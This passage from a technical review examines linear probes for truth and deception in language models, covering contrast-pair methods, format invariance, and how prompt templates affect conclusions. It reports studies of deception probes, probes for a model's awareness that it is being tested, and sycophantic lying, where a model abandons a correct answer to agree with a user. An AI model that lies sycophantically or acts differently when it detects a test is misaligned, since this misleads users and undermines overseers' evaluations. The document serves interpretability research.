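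Suppose the halves of each pair lie at +2 and −2 along one direction, and at +9 and +3 along another. PCA on the differences ranks the second direction higher, because the halves are 6 apart instead of 4. The eigenproblem ranks the first higher, because each pair contributes 2·(4 − 0) = 8 along the first direction and 2·(9 − 36) = −54 along the second.

That explains the results at the full stop after the answer, where PCA on the differences had scored only 51% to 56% on three datasets. The eigenproblem scored 93% on simple comparisons, 99% on cities and 93% on Amazon reviews. It also has no random starting point, so it always gives the same probe. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS at the answer word scored between 49% and 90% depending on the start, while the eigenproblem scored 82%. A version that compares variances by their ratio gave similar results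 on most datasets. All of these figures come from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, so how well the method works on current models is an open question.

### Several features in one set of pairs

The eigenvalues can also reveal faults in the pairs. If the halves differ consistently in one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. This was true for Amazon reviews, but COPA, the dataset of everyday causes and effects, had two large eigenvalues, and those for SNLI fell off gradually. Where the pattern was flatter, CCS's results depended on its starting point, which suggests that it was finding different features from different starts.

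The next step is to sort the questions by their scores along the first eigenvector and read the extreme cases, as Schouten and Bloem did for COPA. For "The scientist conducted an experiment", the option "She fabricated her data" scored 3.91 and "She validated her theory" scored −2.94. For a girl who wanted her parent's approval, running away from home scored 2.58 and obeying the rules scored −3.41. In a question about a wailing baby, where neither option was unpleasant, both options scored close to zero. The direction seemed to track how pleasant an option was, regardless of which option was correct.

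The second eigenvector reached 70% accuracy on the correct option, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS attempts, at 68%. The second component of ordinary PCA on the differences did just as well, at 71%, so most of the benefit comes from using the second direction instead of the first.

Two steps in this diagnosis still needed human judgement. Schouten and Bloem recognised sentiment by reading examples. A firmer test would have people rate how pleasant each option is and then measure how well the direction predicts the ratings. They also needed the correct answers to see that the second direction was the useful one. The eigenvalues show how many features separate the halves, but not what those features are. In the film reviews of Farquhar and colleagues, where "Banana" or "Shed" followed every text, the first eigenvector might well represent the random word and have an eigenvalue as prominent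 as the one for truth.

Schouten and Bloem also used the method to find several features deliberately. For each city, they took four statements, affirming or denying that it is in the right country or a wrong one. They formed all six pairs, stacked the differences in D and solved the same problem. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the base proposition was true, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. The first two are the directions that Bürger and colleagues had found by regression, but Schouten and Bloem's fit used no truth labels.

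The number three partly follows from the design, since the differences among four points never span more than three dimensions. The result is still informative, because the three dimensions could have been different for every city, and they weren't. The four groups have to be centred on one shared average, because every statement that affirms the right country is true, and centring each group separately would subtract the truth signal along with the format.

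### Modelling a format or deleting it

Once a researcher has a direction for the format, it is tempting to delete it from the activations. Deletion replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (x·f)f

where f is the format direction, scaled to length 1. Nothing along f remains, whether it came from the format or from something else. Modelling the format means estimating how much it contributed to each activation and subtracting only that.

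In the toy case with one number per text, subtracting the answer word's average contribution left +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Deleting the answer word's direction would leave zero for every text, because that was the only direction and it also encoded truth.

In a real model, the truth and format directions usually overlap only in part. If their cosine similarity is r, deleting the format direction leaves 1 − r² of the truth signal's variance, which is 64% at a similarity of 0.6 and 19% at 0.9. Whether a probe still works after this loss depends on how noisy the remaining dimensions are.

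Unbalanced data cause a further problem by mixing truth into the format direction. If yes is the right answer to 90% of the questions, the average "Yes" text differs from the average "No" text by 2(a + 0.8·g), where a is the contribution of the answer word and g is that of truth. Suppose that a and g are equally long and at right angles, so that deleting exactly a would leave the truth signal intact. Deleting the mixed direction instead removes 39% of the truth signal's variance and leaves 39% of the answer word's. If yes were always right, both figures would be 50%.

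The weights of a probe that detects the format aren't necessarily the right direction to delete either. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates two groups from the direction in which activations move when a feature changes. The two are the same only if the feature is uncorrelated with the others. Deleting the direction given by a format probe's weights removes the separating direction, but part of the format's effect may remain because it lies along the second direction. Their eigenproblem can't find the two directions separately, because its equations force them to be the same.

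Subtraction also has a limit, since it requires knowing the format of every text. The researcher wrote the answer word, the polarity and the template, so these are known, and balanced data and centring will remove their average effects without removing any of the truth signal, even if the directions overlap completely. The value of an unknown distractor, however, can only be estimated from the activation itself. A linear score that is unaffected by the distractor can't use any part of g that lies along the distractor's direction, so for such a score, modelling the distractor has the same effect as deleting its direction. Modelling still helps to estimate the two directions together, so that less of the truth signal ends up in the distractor's direction, and it shows how much of the scores' variance the distractor explains.

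Schouten and Bloem contrast their aim of finding all the contrasting directions with the cluster normalisation of Laurito and colleagues, which tries to eliminate the less relevant ones. It is safer to find the directions before deleting any. Deleting the direction with the strongest contrast would have removed sentiment on COPA and left a usable direction for the correct answer, but on Amazon reviews it would have removed the truth direction. A researcher who deletes a direction should compare a labelled probe's accuracy before and after, on questions where truth and the format are balanced. If accuracy falls, the deleted direction probably carried truth as well.

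## Testing whether a probe means the same in every format

A probe fitted to bare statements may measure something different when the text is a conversation, a translation or a reply to an instruction. Psychologists face the same problem when they give one questionnaire to several groups of people. Before comparing the groups' scores, they test for measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group.

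### Three levels of invariance

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, used this definition:

F(score | trait, group) = F(score | trait)

Here F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that people with the same trait level have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. The groups may still differ in their trait levels. They can also contain the same people, as when Wu, Li and Zumbo apply the idea to the same respondents at different times. For a probe, truth replaces the trait and format replaces the group.

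The full definition covers the whole distribution of scores, which is a lot to ask, so psychologists usually test it in steps. Write the probe's raw score for a text in format f as

y = τ_f + λ_f·T + ε

where T is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and ε is noise. The intercept τ_f is the midpoint between the average true score and the average false score. The loading λ_f, or slope, is half the distance between them. Each level below assumes the ones above it.

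| Level | Questionnaire | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | The same items reflect the same trait in each group | Some direction separates true from false in each format |
| Same loadings | A given change in the trait changes the answers equally in each group | One direction separates them in all formats, with the same strength |
| Same intercepts | People with the same trait level give the same average answers | One threshold works in all formats |

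Meredith calls the third level strong factorial invariance, and strict factorial invariance if the error variances are equal too.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* describes a failure at the first level. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as 100 different personas. Human answers to these items sort into five groups that match the five traits, but the models' answers did not.

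Meredith's own data fail at the third level. The sample was 86 women and 71 men who took twelve cognitive tests. A model that let some tests have different intercepts and error variances for the two sexes fitted well, with a misfit of 135 where a correct model would average 127. A model that required every difference to come from the shared abilities had a misfit of 191, against an expected 137. One of the tests with different intercepts measured general information, and Meredith attributed the difference to the men's higher level of education, which the test was not designed to measure. The tone or plausibility of a text could shift a probe's scores in the same way.

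This is easier to test for a probe than for a questionnaire, which measures a trait that researchers can't observe directly. If one group agrees more with a questionnaire item, the group may have more of the trait or the item may have a higher intercept for that group, and responses to that item alone can't distinguish the two. A researcher testing a probe knows which texts are true and can write the same propositions in every format, so the average scores of the true and false texts in each format are enough to estimate τ_f and λ_f. However, the labels only record which texts are true. If a format stops the model from working out the answer, the scores will change even if the probe perfectly measures what the model has worked out.

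### How a threshold can fail unnoticed

Suppose that in the original format true texts have an average score of +1 and false texts −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the probe calls a text true if it scores above 0. Here is what four kinds of change do to a balanced set of texts with normally distributed scores:

| Format | Average, true | Average, false | Standard deviation | AUROC | Accuracy |
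|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0.92 | 84% |
| All scores raised by 1.2 | +2.2 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.92 | 70% |
| Half the slope | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Twice the noise | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Reversed | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0.08 | 16% |

Raising all the scores doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays at 0.92. Accuracy falls because the probe now labels most false texts as true. It classifies 99% of the true texts correctly but only 42% of the false ones. Pooling the original and raised formats would hardly reveal the problem, since the AUROC of the mixture is still 0.89.

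Halving the slope lowers accuracy about as much as the shift does. Moving the threshold to 1.2 restores accuracy on the shifted format to 84%, but no threshold raises accuracy above 69% on the format with the halved slope. A weaker slope and more noise can lower AUROC by the same amount, so a researcher also needs the slope and the standard deviation to tell them apart.

Subtracting each format's average score also corrects a shift, as long as true and false texts are equally common. If 90% of the texts in the original format are true, their average score is 0.8. After subtraction, the true texts average +0.2 and the false ones −1.8, and accuracy falls from 84% to 62%. Centring each format separately therefore has the same weakness as centring "Yes" and "No" texts.

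### A test procedure

1. **Write the same propositions in every format,** with equal numbers of true and false texts. Keep some propositions out of the fitting data.
2. **Fit the probe, then freeze all of it.** That includes the weights, the constant and any average that the method subtracts. Recentring the activations in each new format sets the intercept close to zero and makes the third level impossible to test.
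3. **Score every format and compare the intercepts and slopes.** Use the raw scores, not the probabilities.
4. **Refit the probe within each format as well,** which tests the first level.
5. **Report each format separately,** with the frozen probe's AUROC, its accuracy at the original threshold, and its errors on true and false texts.

With 100 true and 100 false texts per format and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each intercept is about 0.07. The standard error of the difference between two formats is about 0.1 if their errors are independent, and usually smaller if the same propositions are hard in both. A difference of 0.2 would be borderline significant, although it lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point. With thousands of texts, almost any two formats will differ significantly, so the size of the difference matters more than its p-value.

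A probe that passes the test across a set of formats may still fail it when each format is divided further. Meredith points out that a test that is invariant between men and women may not be invariant once each sex is split by age. Similarly, a probe could have the same average intercept in two formats even though, between those formats, its intercept rises on one topic and falls on another.

### Longer conversations

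In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested whether a truth direction works in conversations. They started with 5,202 true and false statements on six topics, both affirmative and negated, and put each one into three kinds of short conversation that end with an assistant telling the truth or a falsehood. They also made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk afterward. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and always applied the probe to the final token. To test each topic, they fitted the probe on the other five.

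Probes fitted to bare statements worked well on the short conversations and poorly on the longer ones. A probe fitted to one kind of short conversation also did poorly on the longer versions, so the format of the training data wasn't the only cause. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens then ended every conversation, in both the fitting and the test data, with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether it contained lies. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations but slightly lowered accuracy between some of the short formats. A control phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the gain comes from ending every text the same way.

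The researchers suspected that small talk after a lie weakens the final token's attention to the lie. If so, much of the failure comes from where the probe reads. Later small talk can't change the activation at the end of the lie, so a probe reading that token would give the same score in the short and long versions. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about how the model represented the lie when processing it. Someone monitoring a conversation doesn't know in advance which sentence is false, but could score the last token of every assistant message.

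The study tests the probe's direction but not its threshold, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for every format and topic. This removes any shift of the kind in the table. They acknowledge that the probe can't be used on a single new conversation without a way to find the right centring or a threshold for that format.

### Layers, tasks and instructions

The reversal that Poulis and colleagues saw on negated statements in early layers fails at the same-loadings level, because the slope changes sign. The reversal disappears in later layers. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity-sensitive direction, which follows the base proposition, explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general truth direction explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues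 had found their two-dimensional pattern at layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard that pattern as a transitional stage in the model's processing. A probe can therefore be invariant to negation at one layer and reversed at another layer of the same model.

The layer at which truth becomes readable also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues used six tasks about cities and three about arithmetic. Truth was readable in early layers for simple facts, their negations and two facts joined by "and", but only in later layers for arithmetic and for counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe fitted to the five-city counting task had an AUROC of 0.82 at layer 25. A probe fitted to a two-city version, which a model can solve without counting, scored only 0.57 on the same five-city texts. So truth was partly readable in the five-city task,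 but not along the direction fitted to the two-city task.

Probes already do poorly on the hardest tasks at the first level. A probe fitted and tested on three-step arithmetic scored only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. On counting tasks, scores dropped when the list grew from two cities to three, and changed little with longer lists. The study did not examine the models' own answers, so it is unclear whether the models failed to work out what was true or the probe failed to detect it.

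Poulis and colleagues tested whether instructions change the truth direction by comparing bare statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". The directions for the two formats had low cosine similarity and were almost orthogonal for the simplest tasks. When probes fitted to bare statements were applied to statements with instructions, their AUROC dropped sharply at some layers for plain and negated facts, and at all layers for counting. But different wordings of the instruction gave very similar directions.

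The instructions also improved transfer between some tasks. A probe fitted to one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple fact tasks without instructions and 1.0 with them. A probe fitted to two-step arithmetic transferred weakly without instructions but reached 0.96 with them. In the Gemma models, the main improvement was in transfer from counting to simple facts.

Several controls narrow down the cause:

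- Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon hardly changed the direction.
- Dropping "Answer:" but keeping the question gave nearly the same direction as a bare statement.
- Replacing the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright.", while keeping "Answer:", changed the direction less than the real question did. It also didn't improve transfer between tasks.

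The effect seems to need both the question and the cue to answer. At "Answer:" the model is about to reply, so a probe applied there may partly track the upcoming answer instead of the truth of the statement. All these comparisons used AUROC and probes without a constant term, so they test only the probe's direction, not its threshold.

### Typos, translations and Yoda

A probe may fail to transfer to a new format because the probe is bad or because the model no longer separates true from false in that format. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility by fitting a new probe to every altered version of a dataset. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the texts into French and Spanish, negated them, and put them in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They used four datasets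 and ten models from four families.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, a small neural network, and the model's own judgement after six worked examples all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on plain true and false statements. The AUROC fell steadily for all three as the texts became less likely according to the model. It fell fastest for the model's own judgement, with a slope of −0.64 against −0.43 for the linear probe. Keeping only exam questions that the model could answer correctly raised the AUROC but left the rate of decline about the same.

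Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised, but some are below −1, such as −1.76 for an exam dataset, so they can't be correlation coefficients. This makes comparisons between models only a rough guide. Gemma-3 4B declined least (−0.07) and Llama 3.1 70B most (−1.53), so larger models weren't necessarily more robust.

The type of change also mattered. Translation lowered the AUROC without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to the texts, so unusual wording can't be the whole explanation. Negation lowered neither that likelihood nor the neural-network probe's AUROC. Levinstein and Herrmann had seen similar probes fail on negated statements when they weren't refitted, so Haller and colleagues attributed those failures to the trained probes.

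They attribute the decline under typos and changed word order to the model's representations. The evidence partly supports this, since both the refitted probes and the model's own judgement got worse. But a misspelt name may leave the reader unsure which city a sentence is about, and a machine translation may contain errors. The label then describes the original sentence, while the model sees a different or ambiguous one. Having people judge the altered texts would show how much of the meaning survived. The probes also read only the final token, as in the conversation study.

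### Is there one truth direction?

Researchers disagree about whether models have a universal truth direction that works for every subject and format. Marks and Tegmark provided some of the best early evidence that they do. Their probes, fitted to statements about cities and their negations, reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on negated statements about Spanish words in two LLaMA-2 models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording scores 0.50 on the same transfer, so shared words don't explain the result. However, probes fitted to "larger than" statements scored only 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger one when tested on "smaller than" statements. The wording-only classifier scored 0.00, so the smaller model's probe reversed almost as completely as the classifier did.

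The main evidence against a universal direction comes from question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) fitted probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, on seven datasets ranging from trivia to biology and mathematics. The probes worked on their own datasets and transferred between similar ones, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed on the others. The cosine similarity between probes was usually below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions, and found cosine similarities below 0.15 in two small models, though a third showed partial alignment.

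These cosines are weaker evidence than they look. Two random directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions, like that of the Qwen model in Azizian and colleagues' main tests, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.4 or 0.5 would indicate considerable overlap. Sampling noise also pulls the estimates towards zero, and Armstrong and colleagues estimated each direction from 50 questions. A rough calculation from the signal-to-noise ratio they give for Llama-3.2-1B puts noise at over 60% of the squared length of the science direction. If the other directions are equally noisy, a true cosine of 0.4 would appear as about 0.15.

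Two probes can point in very different directions and still give nearly the same scores. Suppose the activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and that two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The probes' cosine similarity is −0.8, but their scores correlate at 0.998 because the second axis contributes almost nothing to them.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

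cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. If one probe was fitted to that kind of text and separates it almost perfectly, another probe that gives similar scores must do well too. The result does show that a low ordinary cosine can't establish that two probes measure different things. The failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues found are stronger evidence of a difference.

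Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe fitted to any one of them worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, where the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked for a dishonest person's statements, so a true statement counted as a lie. A probe fitted to all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions with many degrees of generality coexist, and that poor transfer from one domain to another doesn't rule out a general direction.

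They are right, but the success of joint fitting doesn't prove that the model has a general direction either. Suppose that two tasks have truth directions at right angles, each with an AUROC of 0.92 as in the earlier example, and equal, independent noise along both. A probe that adds the two directions has an AUROC of 0.84 on each task, even though the tasks share no truth direction. With a stronger signal, it could be nearly perfect on both. On a third task, with a truth direction at right angles to the first two, it would be at chance.

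Azizian and colleagues' results fit this picture. A probe fitted to all seven datasets at once did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than using a separate probe for each dataset. When they left the test dataset out of the fitting, performance dropped substantially. Ying and colleagues also mention that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones. In a smaller Llama model, shifting activations along most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while shifting them along the general direction slightly reduced it.

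A probe for literal truth should rank true statements above false ones with or without the dishonest-person prompt, but the labels reverse that order when the prompt is present. A probe that matches the labels in both cases must be tracking something else, such as whether the statement is what the user asked for. The joint probe may therefore detect dishonesty well without measuring truth.

The two sides are also partly measuring different things. Poulis and colleagues distinguish the truth of a statement in the prompt from the correctness of an answer the model has written. When a model answers wrongly, it has often guessed or represents the wrong answer as true, so a correctness probe probably relies on signs of uncertainty or difficulty. These signs may well differ between trivia and arithmetic, even if the model represents the truth of familiar statements in a single way.

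Sorted by level, the evidence looks like this:

| Study | Truth separable in each format | Same direction works | Same threshold works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ichmoukhamedov and Martens | Yes in short conversations | Yes in short ones, poorly in longer ones | Removed by centring |
| Poulis and colleagues | Yes for simple facts, weakly for hard tasks | Depends on layer, task and instructions | Not tested |
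| Haller and colleagues | Declines with typos, word order and translation | Not tested | Not tested |
| Azizian and colleagues | Yes | Only between similar tasks | Not tested |
| Ying and colleagues | Yes | Yes for five kinds of truth, no for two kinds of lying | Possibly for the joint probe |

The last entry is "possibly" because Ying and colleagues also report accuracies between 0.85 and 1.00 across domains for their first general direction. If they used a single fitted threshold, it worked for every domain in the fitting data. Apart from this result, both sides of the dispute have left the third level almost untested. A claim that a truth direction is universal usually means that it ranks texts correctly. Someone who needs a yes-or-no verdict on a single text still has to check whether the threshold holds.

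Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, say that when invariance fails between two groups, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between them. Both happen with probes. Failures on negation are mostly due to a flawed probe, because adding negated statements to the fitting data usually fixes them. Sycophantic lying looks more like a difference in the model. Probes fitted to ordinary truths, excluding ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Since the method was the same, the further training that produced the chat model probably made its representations of ordinary truth and sycophantic lying less alike.

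When a probe fails in some format, a researcher can first refit it in that format. If the refitted probe also fails, the token it reads may not carry the truth in linear form, and another token is worth trying before concluding that the problem lies in the model. If the refitted probe works, the next step is to fit one probe to several other formats and test it on the format where the original probe failed. If it works there, the original fitting data were too narrow. If it works only on formats it was fitted to, even after the researcher has added many varied ones, the model probably represents truth differently in different formats, and the probe needs labelled examples from each format where it will be used.

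## How many prompt templates a conclusion needs

Invariance tests compare formats a researcher has picked, but readers will usually take a conclusion such as "larger models have clearer truth directions" to hold under templates that nobody tried. Researchers can use generalizability theory to estimate how far such a conclusion would hold with a different choice of templates. Lee Cronbach, who had named response sets in 1946, set out the theory with three colleagues in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*.

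### Splitting the variance of a score

Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, give the example of a clinical exam, where a student's mark depends on the student's ability, the examiner, the person playing the patient and the case. The student is the object of measurement. The examiner, patient and case are facets, or choices that the organisers could have made differently. Cronbach's alpha usually covers only one facet, the choice of items. Generalizability theory splits the variance of the marks among all these sources.

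When researchers compare models by how well a probe works in each, the model is the object of measurement, and the templates and items (the statements or questions) are facets. Suppose model A scores 0.90 with one template and 0.80 with another, while model B scores 0.80 and 0.70. The second template is harder, but A leads by 0.10 on both. If A instead scores 0.90 and 0.70 while B scores 0.80 on both, the models tie on average, and which one wins depends on the template. Only this interaction between model and template can change the ranking, not a difference in difficulty that affects both models equally.

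Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives the coefficient for k templates and n samples of items. In slightly different notation it is

G = V_m / (V_m + V_mt/k + V_mi/n + V_res/(kn))

V_m is the variance between models after averaging over all possible templates and items. V_mt and V_mi are the variances of the model-template and model-item interactions, and V_res is the remaining variance. A coefficient of 1 means that other templates and items would rank the models the same way, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. A claim about a level, such as "the AUROC is above 0.9", needs a stricter coefficient, Φ, whose denominator also includes the effects that raise or lower all models together.

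Take V_m = 4, V_mt = 6, V_mi = 1 and V_res = 5:

| Templates (k) | Item samples (n) | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.84 |

With one template, the coefficient cannot exceed 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40, however many items are used. With many items, reaching 0.80 requires about 4·V_mt/V_m templates, which is six here.

A single-template study can look very precise. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, explain that a facet is random if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the conditions tested, and fixed if the conclusion covers only those conditions. If the template is treated as fixed, V_mt counts as signal, and the coefficient in the second row rises from 0.40 to 0.99. The higher figure is correct, but it only describes how the models compare under that template.

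### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël applied the theory to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Such a probe is the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six announcements of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and put them around identical task text. Each pair gave one direction per model, which Noël scored on 400 separate prompts labelled as testing or ordinary use. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so a reversed direction counts as much as a correct one.

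Here are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. All three use the same test announcement, about a trial that human supervisors are watching, and differ only in the description of ordinary use:

| Ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
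| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Someone using only the first pair would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size, and someone using only the third would conclude the opposite. Two earlier studies disagreed in this way. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that awareness rises with size, while Manek (2026) reported that it falls.

Four models are very few for a correlation. In the last row, the three larger models are practically level, so the −0.82 depends on the smallest model alone. But the differences between pairs aren't just noise from the choice of items. When Noël recalculated the slopes on separate halves of the 400 prompts, they correlated at 0.87, after correction for the smaller samples. Noël then repeated the experiment on two other model families:

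| Family | Models | Range of correlations | Share positive | Variance due to the model | G with one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

Noël's main analysis of Qwen2.5 uses a slightly different calculation and gives a coefficient of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The remaining gap to 1 comes from the limited set of items.

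Noël nevertheless suggests that about nine wordings would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80. This assumes that the models really differ as much as their published scores, which have a spread of 0.102, but the spread was only 0.023 after averaging over wordings. The assumption is charitable, as Noël says, because each published score comes from a single wording and so includes the interaction that extra wordings are meant to average out. With the measured variances, the coefficient for one wording cannot exceed 0.021 even with unlimited items, and reaching 0.80 would take nearly 190 wordings. The same calculation gave ten wordings for OLMo-2, where the models differed more.

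The 36 pairs also provide less evidence than 36 independent wordings would, because each announcement appears in six of them. Treating them as independent would have inflated the coefficient for the whole design from 0.257 to 0.629. A researcher who combines five instructions with four sets of answer words has the same problem, and should analyse instructions and answer words as separate facets instead of counting 20 templates.

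The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions built from the same pair, using different halves of the items, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. The scores from different pairs also disagreed, so the low cosine reflects a real difference here.

Details that papers often leave out also mattered. Noël tried 12 versions of the analysis that all fitted the published description, varying which layers and tokens were included, whether long prompts were cut, and how the file encoded line breaks. These choices explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component.

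### Were the wordings too different?

Critics could object that Noël wrote an unusually diverse set of prompts and then measured that diversity. Noël replies that the correlations in both earlier studies fall within the range of the 36 pairs, so the set includes current practice and doesn't go beyond it.

This reply is weak because the range runs from −0.988 to +0.939 and a correlation can only lie between −1 and +1, so almost any published value would have fallen inside it. Testing wordings that other researchers have used in the same design would be more convincing. Noël concedes that the size of the wording effect is specific to this set of wordings.

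The three descriptions of ordinary use are also not paraphrases of one another. An agent doing a job and a person chatting in private are different situations, and a direction that separates either from a supervised trial will include some of that difference. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, would treat a rewording that changes the task as a different instrument. But "ordinary use" covers all these situations, and the usual method gives researchers no basis for choosing among them. The objection therefore concerns the size of the problem more than its existence.

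### What carries over to truth probes

Noël points out that researchers build truth directions by the same method. The basic argument applies fully to them. With a single template, a model's general score can't be separated from its response to that template, no matter how many statements are added. The numbers don't carry over, for three reasons.

In Noël's experiment, the two halves of each comparison differed only in wording. The two halves of a truth contrast pair share a template, so the template's average effect cancels when one half is subtracted from the other. Centring within each template also removes the interaction between template and answer word. The only template effect left is any change to the truth direction itself.

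The number of items probably matters more for truth. When the task text was held constant, one item recovered Noël's direction for a pair almost exactly (cosine 0.9925). On Manek's more varied prompts, one item gave a cosine of only 0.138. A single pair of statements about cats would also be a poor guide to truth in general.

The third reason is that the coefficient depends on how different the models are. In the 2022 results of Burns and colleagues, the five models' average CCS accuracies have a variance of about 86 squared percentage points, while a standard deviation of 3.2 points across templates gives a variance of about 10. If we ignore differences between datasets, the coefficient for one template is roughly 0.9. One template could therefore be enough to rank five very different models, but it might not be enough to rank four sizes of the same model. Answering this properly would require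 Noël's crossed design with true and false statements.

Probes built from honest and dishonest instructions are much closer to Noël's case. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained its deception probes to distinguish between two system prompts placed before the same fact. In both models tested, the wording of those prompts explained about 71% of the variance in performance, while the choice of facts and the choice of layer each explained less than 6%.

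Evidence on how much paraphrasing matters is mixed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an honesty direction to TruthfulQA questions in five models. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on questions in the original style but between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded ones, even when the rewording only replaced words with synonyms. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that answer style accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the part of Qwen2-7B's activations that best separated correct from incorrect answers. But its paraphrases only added openings such as "Simply put," to the same answer. The researchers had also chosen that part of the activations for its link to correctness, which makes a low figure for style more likely.

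Adding near-copies of a template won't do much to support a conclusion. In tests by Poulis and colleagues, rewording the instruction changed the truth direction far less than leaving it out, so we may learn little from ten rewordings of one instruction about how a probe behaves when there is no instruction.

Prompt wording is not always the main source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a safety benchmark in which language models judge the answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result. The main effect of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%, although the interaction between prompt and judge added 12.4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, all prompt effects together accounted for 2.7%. Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot study to find which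 choices matter before spending the rest of the budget.

### Which parts of a template to vary

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared how different parts of a prompt affect language models' answers to questionnaires. They tested 13 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using five personas, such as a 28-year-old who likes photography and yoga. They also varied the persona's description, the instruction, the questionnaire item and the option symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E), with five versions of each. They reworded the descriptions themselves and took or adapted nearly everything else from published research. All the combinations together made 3,125 prompts per item. Only the persona should affect the answers, so the researchers call the other effects prompt artifacts.

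On a Big Five personality questionnaire, switching between supposedly equivalent prompts moved a model's answers by 0.50 to 1.05 steps on average, on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols moved answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. Schwager and colleagues compared these four artifacts with the persona itself by dividing the total variation the artifacts explained by the variation all five components explained. This artifact share often exceeded 50%, even for some items in the 14-billion-parameter models. On a questionnaire about darker traits, the median item's share was between 80% and 100% in most models.

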